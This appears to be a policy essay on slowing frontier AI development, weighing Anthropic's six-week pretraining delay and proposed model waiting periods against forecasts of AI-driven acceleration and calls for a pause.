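People outside the labs have asked for more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If talks failed and China was determined to race, the project would have America resume as slowly as it could without losing. Paul Christiano, whose ideas helped shape the first safety frameworks, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

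Amodei may reject a pause because he thinks it would make the world less safe. He also runs a company that a long pause would badly hurt, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influences him. In his favour, he wants the government to be able to block training and internal use of dangerous models, a power that could stop Anthropic as well as its rivals.

### A six-week delay and a doubled pace

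In November, Anthropic decided on its own to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explains that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. He calls six weeks very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

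Lifland's group forecast that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is so short because Anthropic's other research continues.

Amodei's proposed waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, would do more. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) also estimated the effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They point out that researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

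| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

Both sets of forecasts use the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. They also assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research. Even with that assumption, the 60-day wait falls well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide.

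The training delay may still be worthwhile if it makes the next model harder to steal or better behaved. It also shows that a leading developer can give up some time without an accident forcing it to. As compensation for speeding up AI, though, it is tiny. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in November, a year's progress takes six months. Even at 1.3 times the old pace, it takes about 12 weeks less than a year. (This is only a rough comparison with the two to three days, because test scores and dangerous capabilities are different things.)

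Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

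None of this measures how much Anthropic speeds up everyone else. Rivals have powerful AI tools of their own and might be moving almost as fast without Anthropic. But Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence suggests the company thinks it has discoveries worth copying, so the critic's guess of six months is not absurd. METR's report can't confirm it, though.

The speed-up also makes slow policy victories less valuable. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of its protections would not apply until mid-2028 because of its 18-month delay.
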